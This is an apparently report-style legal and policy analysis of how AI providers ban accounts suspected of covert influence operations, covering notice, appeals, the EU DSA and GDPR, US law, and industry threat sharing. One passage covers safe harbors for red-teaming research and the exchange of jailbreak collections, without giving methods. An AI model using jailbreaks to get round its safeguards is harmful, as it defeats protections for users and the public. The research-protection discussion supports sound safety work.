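Naming the policy category in a ban notice reveals little that a real offender could use. The log4j case is a fair test of how much it helps a banned user, although the accusation there was hacking rather than coordinated inauthentic behavior. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer their own Samsung television. Because the notice named "Cyber Abuse", they could point to that work and explain why it was harmless. An OpenAI researcher known as roon replied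 publicly that the company had never banned reverse engineering and that such blocks were mostly accidents. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The public argument probably helped as much as the label did, but without the label the researcher would have had much less to respond to.

If a provider tells one member of a cluster that it suspects propaganda while it is still looking for the others, they may delete their records or move elsewhere. This is the best objection to disclosing this much, and it justifies delaying the notice by days or perhaps a few weeks, but not withholding it permanently.

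A summary of grounds is harder to judge. It would tell an operator which parts of the operation gave it away, and an operator who received 30 different summaries could compare them. The provider could reduce this risk by sending everyone in a cluster the same text and describing technical links only in general terms. OpenAI already publishes summaries of this kind, and often more detailed ones, as it did for the two Chinese clusters in June. In an earlier report, it explained that the user behind a supposed Russian troll account had mainly instructed the model to be argumentative. A company that can publish this much can usually tell the person concerned. OpenAI does choose which cases to publicize and can leave out its best methods, whereas a duty to every user would cover cases where the only evidence is a secret signal. But a ban based on a single secret signal is also the kind most likely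 to be a mistake.

The argument for secrecy mostly justifies withholding the full evidence from a banned user. Login records and matching addresses would show the next operation how to avoid detection, and the file might identify a tipster or other, innocent users. Someone still needs to test that evidence, so the natural alternative is to show it in confidence to an independent reviewer. Social media companies have been reluctant to do even that. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of suspension cases platforms don't supply the content its reviewers need.

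### A proposal for independent review, and what came of it

Longpre and colleagues proposed something close to this for researchers who test AI models for flaws. Testing often means asking for things that the rules forbid. For example, someone studying whether a chatbot will write Kremlin talking points in thirty voices has to make the same requests as a propagandist. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research.

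They asked companies for two commitments. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts. The authors suggested two ways to do the latter:

- Review before the research. Universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under their access keys.
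- Review after a suspension. The company would run an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes, ideally with outside reviewers, and would reinstate anyone who had acted in good faith.

The second route is more useful to journalists and activists, who can't register every sensitive project in advance. It would also limit favoritism. The authors described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved access to its programs, and rvarella similarly complained of lacking the "thousands of followers" that had helped others. Deciding who is acting in good faith is hard. The proposal would judge conduct afterwards against rules fixed in advance, so a malicious user would gain nothing by merely claiming to be a researcher.

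The companies adopted some of the proposed legal protections. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* notes that Cohere allowed stress testing of its models but made no explicit legal promise. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But OpenAI's 2025 usage policies, since replaced, prohibited "unsolicited safety testing".

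In 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report security flaws, introduced a voluntary safe harbor for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participating companies promise not to take legal action and to support researchers who face it from others. These promises concern lawsuits, and a company can close an account without suing. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programs.

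Advance approval by the company doesn't seem to be enough. One of the Pro subscribers who lost an account on 7 November was enrolled in OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists, according to VPNLab.io. The subscriber suspected that connecting through VPN servers in several countries had triggered the ban, but OpenAI's support account gave no reason and directed them to the appeal form.

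## Legal rights and outside review

In most of the world, a banned user gets only the appeal that the provider chooses to offer. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services moderate content and accounts, legally requires parts of that process. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, calls its moderation rules "due process regulation for companies". How many of these rules a banned ChatGPT or Claude user can rely on depends on how the law classifies a chatbot, which no court appears to have decided.

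### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA sorts services into nested categories and puts heavier duties on the narrower ones. The broadest category, intermediary services, includes companies that only carry data, such as internet access providers. Hosting services store information at a user's request. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public.

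| Article | Services it binds | What a banned user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 14, terms and conditions | All intermediary services | Published rules, and enforcement that is diligent, objective and proportionate and respects freedom of expression |
| 17, statement of reasons | Hosting services | The facts, the rule, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the ban |
| 20, internal complaints | Online platforms | A free appeal for at least six months, under the supervision of qualified staff |
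| 21, outside dispute bodies | Online platforms | Review by a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform |

Small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large to qualify.

Article 14 covers the most services but gives users the least help in challenging a ban. Its proportionality rule is a good argument against closing 60 accounts because of one employee. However, Husovec points out that services subject only to the general rules don't have to justify individual decisions or hear appeals, so the user would need a regulator or a court to enforce the rule.

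Article 17 is much more specific. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires a statement of reasons to include "the facts and circumstances relied on" and explain why the user's information broke the rule, so naming the rule would not be enough. If a provider banned a translator because their text had appeared on a covert operation's website, it would have to tell them so. The provider only has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, so it could probably keep its detection methods secret.

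The duty under Article 17 applies from the day of the ban at the latest, whatever the reason for the ban. A provider that is still looking for the rest of a cluster has a sensible argument for waiting a few days, but the article makes no allowance for this. It exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam. Political propaganda is not usually commercial, even when a firm is paid to produce it, so a provider would struggle to fit a covert influence operation into that exemption.

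One gap in Article 17 is that it applies only when the provider objects to information that the user provided. Husovec reads this as covering behavior as well as content, because the drafters clearly meant to include both. On that reading, it covers a ban for running fake personas. A ban for logging in from Tehran fits less well, because the provider objects to where the user is. A provider that relies on its regional rule might therefore owe no statement of reasons.

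The other gap is that the statement can leave out informal tips. It must indicate whether the provider acted on a formal notice or on its own initiative, and OpenAI counts any action taken without a prior official order or formal notice as "own-initiative." If an informal lead from Meta started an investigation, the user could receive a statement describing it as OpenAI's own initiative. That would be accurate under the law's definitions, but it wouldn't help the user find out who had accused them.

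Article 20 comes close to meeting the fourth test for a fair ban, which is review by someone other than whoever made the original decision. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not "solely on the basis of automated means". It must reverse the ban if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify it. But the article doesn't require a reviewer who had no part in the ban. One ChatGPT customer described an appeal that was rejected in about a minute, which would be difficult to reconcile with Article 20 if the article applied.

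Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators certify dispute bodies, which must be financially independent of platforms and users and must not pay their reviewers according to the outcome. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a highly complex case. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and a platform that loses also covers the user's reasonable expenses. Users can go to court at any stage.

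### Is a chatbot an online platform?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only Google Search and Bing had been designated before, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In its help article *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI has since reported about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the six months to September 2026, up from the 159.1 million it had declared earlier.

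The designation does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it doesn't by itself make Articles 20 and 21 apply. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists the duties it adds, including annual audits, risk assessments, data access for approved researchers and public reports on moderation. None of these duties gives an individual a way to contest a ban. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

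The designation could still help banned users indirectly. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the risk assessments must cover effects on fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably expect OpenAI to consider whether it wrongly bans journalists, and could ask for figures on this. That might improve the system over a few years, but it would not help a reporter who recently lost an account.

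It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They consider it an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated in its own right.

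*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), published by the policy organization The Future Society, is the most detailed attempt to classify the chat function. It starts with whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Hacker and other legal scholars argued in 2023 that it is not, because the model writes the text and the user only asks for it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers. But users provide their prompts, and ChatGPT has to store them to continue a conversation or show the history. Lorente and Gardhouse treat this as an implicit request for storage, which they think is enough to count as hosting.

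This argument is good for ordinary chats but weaker for temporary ones. A user who chooses a temporary chat is asking the service not to keep it, although OpenAI retains such chats for 30 days. If a court required that the user actually want the storage, Article 17 might cover saved conversations but not temporary ones, which would be a strange basis for deciding who gets reasons for a ban.

Lorente and Gardhouse next ask whether ChatGPT spreads users' information to the public, which the DSA defines as making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Private prompts don't meet this definition. They say shared conversations don't either, because a stranger without the link can't find them in ChatGPT. But custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users make with their own instructions, usually meet it, because anyone with an account can search for the public ones.

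On one reading of the EU's Digital Services Act, a banned ChatGPT user is owed a statement of reasons, but the rights to appeal and outside review in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to the public parts of the service. Suppose OpenAI wrongly places two translators in the same cluster, and one of them once published a custom GPT for converting recipes. That translator could argue that the ban ended their use of an online platform and demand both. The other could not, even though the evidence against them is the same.

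Husovec explains that the DSA focuses on public-facing platforms because most of the friction over moderation arises there, and its drafters didn't want to burden services more remote from it. Closing a ChatGPT account removes nothing that the public could see. But Husovec also agrees, "to a limited extent", that procedural rights should grow with the severity of the measure, and gives account terminations as an example of a decision that might deserve a highly structured process. An accusation of working for a foreign propaganda service seems at least as severe as losing a Facebook page, so the better rule would probably depend on the consequences for the user. Adopting it would require changing the DSA, whose text ties Articles 20 and 21 to public dissemination.

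### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as covered

OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. Its first report, for 2024, included ChatGPT accounts terminated for content-related violations. OpenAI therefore counts at least some bans as content moderation under the DSA. However, a company can report a ban without accepting that the user has a right to outside review, because the duty to report on moderation applies to all intermediary services.

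The 2025 report also states that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page says only that it "may" explain a ban, which falls short of Article 17's requirement that hosting services give reasons. The page doesn't mention outside dispute bodies either. Online platforms must make information about those bodies easy to find, so the omission suggests that OpenAI does not think Article 21 applies to ordinary bans, or has not considered the question.

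OpenAI publishes its EU figures in spreadsheets based on the European Commission's templates. The figures are a poor guide to how many people it banned, because OpenAI counts each measure separately when it takes several against one item.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is vaguer about scope, stating that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA without listing them. It describes blocking illegal links in web search and taking "account-level actions" on in-scope services, so Anthropic probably accepts that the DSA covers its search feature. A banned Claude user in Germany can't tell from the report whether the DSA requires Anthropic to give reasons for the ban.

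Anthropic also reports that it had well below 45 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2025. That is too few for designation, but Articles 14, 17, 20 and 21 have no such threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a simpler problem with Article 12, which requires every intermediary service to give users a contact point. Under the text in *Chapter III*, published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, users must be able to choose a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools". OpenAI offers EU users an AI chat interface and an American toll-free telephone number. Anthropic offers a chat tool on its support page. This may be enough if a person takes over when the chatbot can't help. The right to reach a person is probably the most useful of these rights for someone wrongly banned by an automated system.

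### How outside review works for social media

Appeals change many decisions on platforms clearly covered by the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions users contested internally. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a 39 percent reversal rate for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome.

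These averages combine very different rates. SHEIN, an online shop, reversed 93.5 percent of the decisions that its users contested, and YouTube reversed 9.6 percent. Anthropic's rate of 10.6 percent for the first half of 2026 is close to YouTube's, but the similarity means little, because contested decisions can have as little in common as a dispute over a product listing and one over a ban for political deception.

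Maynard's data also show that users can be penalized for persisting. Very large platforms suspended users 1.65 million times for "manifestly unfounded complaints", nearly all of them on YouTube. OpenAI warns on its page that misusing its complaints process may also lead to action. A wrongly banned person who doesn't know the accusation can easily send several weak appeals in a row, because they have to guess what to rebut each time.

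Maynard counts 14,989 disputes taken to an outside body in the half-year, only about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5 percent of the disputes in which the body reached a decision. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient toward themselves.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions, and 88 percent went against the platform. But 7,378 of the decisions were defaults, which users won automatically because the platform had not sent the disputed material. When the Appeals Centre could examine the material, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Much of the 85.5 percent therefore probably reflects cases in which platforms didn't send the material.

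Outside review of suspensions depends on the evidence platforms provide. Since June 2025, the Appeals Centre has received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which over 5,000 were eligible. It had enough evidence to decide fewer than 150 on their merits, and it overturned about 35 percent of those. That rate can't be applied to the other suspensions because it depends on which files the platforms chose to send. The Appeals Centre reports that some platforms claimed they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the user's profile bio.

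The process can work when a platform cooperates. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech, and TikTok sent the post to the Appeals Centre in May. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone, and TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out the decision. In a default case, the user receives a favorable ruling that the platform is free to ignore, and the Centre has no consistent data on how often platforms comply.

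YouTube has defended its reluctance to cooperate on privacy grounds. In The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025), a spokesperson says that the Appeals Centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing user data. This objection would be stronger for an AI provider, because a reviewer would need more private data. The Appeals Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but one prompt asking for a short political comment can't show whether an account was part of an influence operation. A reviewer would need private conversations, login records and links to other accounts, some of which may belong to innocent people.

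The Appeals Centre can't currently hear disputes over AI bans because it covers six social media services and no chatbots. It also excludes disputes about impersonation, which is central to most allegations of covert influence. A dispute body for AI bans would need staff with security training, a confidential way of viewing files and authority to tell the user the gist of the accusation. Article 21 of the DSA lets a regulator certify a body for a particular field, so one could specialize in these cases. But unless AI providers clearly count as online platforms, it could hear cases only with their consent.

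### Data-protection law and automated bans

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, avoids the classification problem because it applies to nearly any company that handles personal data. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, if the company got the data from someone else, to any available information about its source. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can usually also learn the names of the recipients of their data. A banned user could therefore ask whether another company sent a tip and who the provider shared their data with. Article 15 also protects other people's rights, so the provider could remove details about a tipster or other members of the cluster.

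Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions in some situations, such as when a contract requires them, but they must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These safeguards are close to the third test for a fair ban, a chance to answer the evidence.

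The main difficulty for a banned AI user is that Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. OpenAI's 2024 report indicated that the violations leading to termination were typically found through manual review. If an investigator spent days on a cluster of accounts before closing it, Article 22 almost certainly doesn't apply. It is more promising for someone banned afterwards because an automated search matched their habits to those of a real operative.

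Three sets of court cases bear on how much human involvement is enough.

- **SCHUFA.** In December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that sold scores predicting whether people would repay loans. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's flag might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always accept it. A provider that banned people mainly because of another company's automated flag would be an even closer match.
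- **Uber.** Several drivers sued after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered it to explain the automated decisions.
- **X.** In 2023, X restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after a post about the EU's proposed rules on child sexual abuse material. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that this was an automated decision with a significant effect on Mekić, who used the account professionally. In a parallel case, it held that X had breached the DSA by failing to provide adequate reasons and a proper contact point.

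The Uber case is the most useful precedent for bans. If a human reviewer spends a minute on an appeal and can't say what they considered, that review looks much like the one the Court of Appeal rejected. But the drivers had lost their income. A freelance translator or newsroom editor who depends on ChatGPT could make a similar argument, while someone who used it to plan holidays probably could not.

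In February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This would let someone outside the company test the evidence without making the detection method public. However, the right applies only to automated decisions, so a provider that relied on human investigators could refuse a similar request.

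Exercising these rights can be slow. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for their data and the names of companies that had supplied or received it, and also asked whether any of the processing fell under Article 22. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI had banned them. The person complained to the Dutch regulator in October 2023, and the case moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, in April 2024.

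OpenAI sent the person a copy of their data in October 2024, 16 months after the request, although the GDPR normally allows one month. The record of OpenAI's explanations includes who had received the data but nothing about Article 22. The person replied that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI wrote again, the person didn't respond to the regulator's next message, and the Commission treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It closed the file almost two years after the original request.

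A banned user might get a better result now that OpenAI has had more practice with access requests. But a request is unlikely to recover drafts an editor needs tonight. It is mainly useful for finding out later what went wrong, and perhaps for gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

### The German rule on hearing users first

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further than the DSA on when a platform must notify users. On 29 July 2021, it ruled on two cases in which Facebook had removed posts as hate speech and restricted the users' accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid speech that the criminal law permits, but found its terms invalid because they didn't commit the company to a fair procedure. Facebook had to tell users about a removed post, at least afterwards. Before suspending an account, it had to inform the user, give reasons, let them reply and then decide again.

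The court based this on German law about unfair standard terms, so a banned AI user wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot is an online platform. But the court's reasoning depended partly on freedom of expression, which it weighed against Facebook's freedom to run its business. An AI provider would answer that its customers can still publish whatever they like. It might also argue that the DSA has since replaced the German rule with a duty to give reasons at the time of the ban and hear complaints afterwards. A company that also denies being subject to Article 20 of the DSA would find that second argument awkward to make.

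The court allowed companies to skip the prior hearing in narrowly defined cases if their terms set out those cases. A provider could write such an exception for clusters of accounts it is still investigating, where a warning might alert the other operators. An exception for every suspected account would be harder to justify, especially if an operation has reached almost nobody and the user has a registered address and phone number.

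### The position in the United States

American law gives banned users little protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Prager University v. Google* (2020) that YouTube does not become a state actor merely by hosting a public forum. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over removing other people's content. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court relied on it to dismiss claims by a journalist whom Twitter had permanently banned. She argued that Twitter had broken its promises, but its terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason.

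No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects an AI provider that bans a chatbot user, and the law doesn't fit the situation perfectly because it was written for services that publish what users post. The provider may not need that protection if its contract permits termination on suspicion, since the customer would then have little to sue over except perhaps the unused part of a subscription.

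A few states have tried to require more. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest social media platforms to explain removals and run a complaints system. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the litigation over the law back to the lower courts, but indicated that a platform's choices about its main feeds are protected speech. The law defines platforms by whether users post to other users, so it would probably exclude a chatbot for much the same reason that Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA might.

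A banned American has better prospects in two situations. If the provider falsely told others that a named customer worked for a foreign government, the customer could sue for defamation, though companies that share warnings in good faith often have a legal defense. If officials pressured the provider into the ban, the First Amendment applies. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on its behalf.

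A user who claims that government pressure led to a ban would have trouble proving it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about government pressure on social media because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the specific restrictions. A user who receives no reasons for a ban has almost no way to show what caused it. An EU user could at least ask for the source of the data under Article 15 of the GDPR.

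### What a user in Iran or Russia can invoke

The DSA protects people and organizations in the EU, whatever their nationality. In the example of the newsroom with one shared account, an editor in Berlin could demand a statement of reasons, make a GDPR request and go to a German court. A colleague in Istanbul would have to rely on Turkey's data-protection law, which gives a narrower right to object to automated results, and the contributor in Tehran would have almost no legal recourse.

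The GDPR offers slightly more protection in principle. It covers data that a company's European office processes, even if the person lives elsewhere. PPC Land notes that OpenAI's Irish company is responsible for users' data under its European privacy policy. Someone in Moscow whose VPN made the account look German might argue that the Irish company held their data and owed them a reply. But they would have to prove their identity to make the request, and would probably have to admit to using the service from a banned country.

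American constitutional law doesn't help foreign users abroad either, because the Supreme Court stated in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign citizens outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. That leaves them with local courts, but a Russian who works secretly for an exiled outlet can't safely ask a Moscow judge to restore a banned account, especially if the authorities have declared the outlet "undesirable", which makes taking part in its work an offence.

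The practical answer for people in this position is to have someone in the EU hold the account. A newsroom registered in Germany, for example, can ask for reasons and challenge the ban without identifying a contributor in Tehran. Only individuals can make GDPR requests, so its editor should also be a named user.

Enforcement is uncertain even if the account holder is in Germany. The editor could complain to the German DSA regulator, which would pass a case about OpenAI to its Irish counterpart. But PPC Land reports that the German regulator acted on only 1.3 percent of the complaints it received in its first year. A German court could move faster if it issued an urgent order, and it would be the first body outside the company that could make the provider restore the account.

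## What companies share about banned accounts and how errors spread

If a German court ordered OpenAI to restore the newsroom's account, the order would bind only OpenAI. Any competitor or police force that OpenAI had already told about the newsroom could keep treating it as a front. A provider can share its suspicions through four channels, each carrying different information.

| Channel | What passes | What the receiver does |
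|---|---|---|
| Published threat report | Methods, sample posts and web addresses, sometimes an organization's name | Searches its own records for the same operation |
| Direct tip to another company | Account identifiers or technical indicators | Investigates the accounts that match |
| Industry body | Whatever the members' agreement allows | Checks its own service under the body's rules |
| Referral to a government | Rarely made public, but possibly a name | Decides whether to investigate, usually in private |

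### Published reports

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI began investigating after reading Meta's threat report for the second quarter of 2024. Meta had published indicators from outside ChatGPT, so OpenAI could look for the accounts that generated the operation's text without Meta sending it anything privately.

Publication also helped OpenAI connect two operations. *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes a cluster that used OpenAI's API to write comments for X and Facebook. Many praised Azerbaijan or defended its human rights record, but the range of other topics suggested a commercial operation. In spring 2025, Anthropic exposed a service that used Claude to decide when more than 100 social media bot accounts should comment, like or share. That October, OpenAI wrote that the operation Anthropic exposed had links to the same actor as A2Z, and credited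 Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection.

This is a good argument for sharing, because a company that OpenAI had banned was apparently able to use a competitor's model. OpenAI did not say whether the operator moved to Claude after the ban or had used both all along, and it did not publish what connected the two cases. If the same X accounts had posted text from both models, the link would be close to certain. Similar clients and methods would be much weaker evidence, because firms that sell the same service tend to work in similar ways.

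Outsiders can correct a mistake that a company publishes, but they can't check a tip that one company sends privately to another. OpenAI originally placed Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites in the UK. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without their administrators knowing. OpenAI revised its rating in October 2025 and explained why, but for about a year readers could have concluded that the sites' owners were cooperating with a Russian operation.

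### Direct tips

OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes a tip that worked well. OpenAI had traced comments from the Iranian operation to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. After it banned the ChatGPT accounts and shared information, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network. OpenAI knew what the operators had written, and Meta could check the suspicion against its own records of the Instagram account, which OpenAI lacked.

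OpenAI usually discloses less about its tips. In October 2025, it ended each of its write-ups of three hacking cases by stating that it had "shared relevant indicators" with partners, without listing the indicators or the partners. An indicator could be a code that identifies a malicious file, a server address, or an email address. Sharing a server address by mistake might inconvenience the server's users for a while, but sharing a person's email address can affect them on every service where they registered with it.

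An identifier can also be far better evidence than a VPN or a language. In one of the hacking cases, an email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also sent phishing messages, according to security companies. Yet hackers often send phishing messages from mailboxes they have broken into, so the address could belong to a victim. OpenAI had other evidence in that case, including requests for phishing emails and malware. A company that received only the address would not have that evidence.

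### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities.** These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the deliberate corruption of training data.
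- **Threats.** These are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about potential "threat actors" and technical indicators of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The stated focus of this sharing was national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum also announced plans to include non-member AI companies and build channels with governments.

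In May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies taking part in the agreement and called its scope "deliberately narrow". The companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling threat actors.

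There is no public evidence that members have used the Forum to share information about accounts banned for influence operations. Neither of its 2026 papers mentions such operations. The definition of a threat also fits these operations badly, because a propagandist who asks for 30 short comments is using the model in the ordinary way, not attacking it. In October 2025, seven months after the members signed the agreement, OpenAI credited Anthropic's public reporting for the A2Z link, which suggests that companies were still sharing this kind of information by publishing it.

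Still, the agreement's wording on unauthorized access could be read to cover a user in China who connects through a VPN, since OpenAI forbids that access. Before the agreement, the Forum also briefed researchers at member companies on lessons from OpenAI's threat reports, which cover influence operations. Members may therefore have discussed published cases of this kind, but that doesn't mean they shared lists of accounts.

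Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) suggests that companies may be using the Forum for a wider range of purposes. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to build its own model. This is largely a commercial threat and a breach of the terms of service, and it doesn't clearly fit the Forum's original focus. Influence operations also break the terms of service, so members could extend the exchange to them by similar reasoning. Outsiders might learn of such a change only from the press.

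Antitrust law makes companies cautious about sharing information. The Forum designed its system to comply with that law, and warned in its May paper that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine the system. One provider can generally refuse a customer for its own reasons, but competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may be organizing a boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas securities dealer, largely because it had not given the dealer reasons or a hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court held that a lack of procedure does not by itself make an expulsion illegal.

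In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A shared list of people to refuse would be harder to defend. Fairness requires providers to share evidence and let each company decide for itself, and the legal risk gives them another reason to do so.

### Lantern, the nearest working exchange

In 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched Lantern, a program for companies to share signals about offenders who move between services. According to its *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled by the end of that year. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025. About 58 percent were web addresses and 38 percent were hashes, short codes that identify a file without sending it. Only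 6,941, or 0.7 percent, were account information.

A company must review the violation by hand before uploading a signal, and must attach at least one tag from a shared list. A company that receives a signal must find a violation of its own rules before acting. In one case, Meta shared signals from an investigation into an adult distributing abuse material. Block, a payments company, used the signals to find 18 Cash App accounts that seemed to belong to buyers or sellers. It closed the accounts and told the authorities. Law enforcement confirmed that Meta's information contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

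Lantern participants reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025, more than four times the number of account signals. Signals from one investigation led Block to 18 accounts, so a mistaken investigation could also affect many people. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives a total of 102,082 accounts for 2024. The drop does not show that accuracy changed, because reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they process signals and count results.

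The Tech Coalition does not publish how many signals were wrong, how many bans companies reversed or how many appeals succeeded, though its consultant, BSR, had recommended counting wrong signals and reversed bans. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that signals lose context when they move between companies, and that several companies might act on the same unsubstantiated signal, some without reviewing it themselves. A wrongly accused person would then have to appeal to each company separately, perhaps without knowing that their conduct on another service was the cause. The Tech Coalition replied that it had implemented nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten.

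Only the company that uploaded a mistaken signal can delete it. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, so its figures don't separate mistakes from expired signals. Deleting a signal also doesn't reverse a ban that another company has already imposed.

The Tech Coalition says financial institutions can receive signals but not contribute them. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* records that 1,935 signals supported 108 investigations in the trial before these institutions were admitted. A mistake in this part of the program could cause someone to lose a payment account as well as a social media page.

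Lantern would be hard to adapt to influence operations. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever uploads it, so a matching hash is strong evidence. GIFCT, an industry forum, also uses hash matching for terrorist content. BSR thought the risks were greater for less clearly defined behavior, such as grooming. Covert influence is even harder to define by its content, which is often lawful. An exchange for influence cases would probably depend far more on account information, which is the riskiest kind of signal and the smallest part of Lantern.

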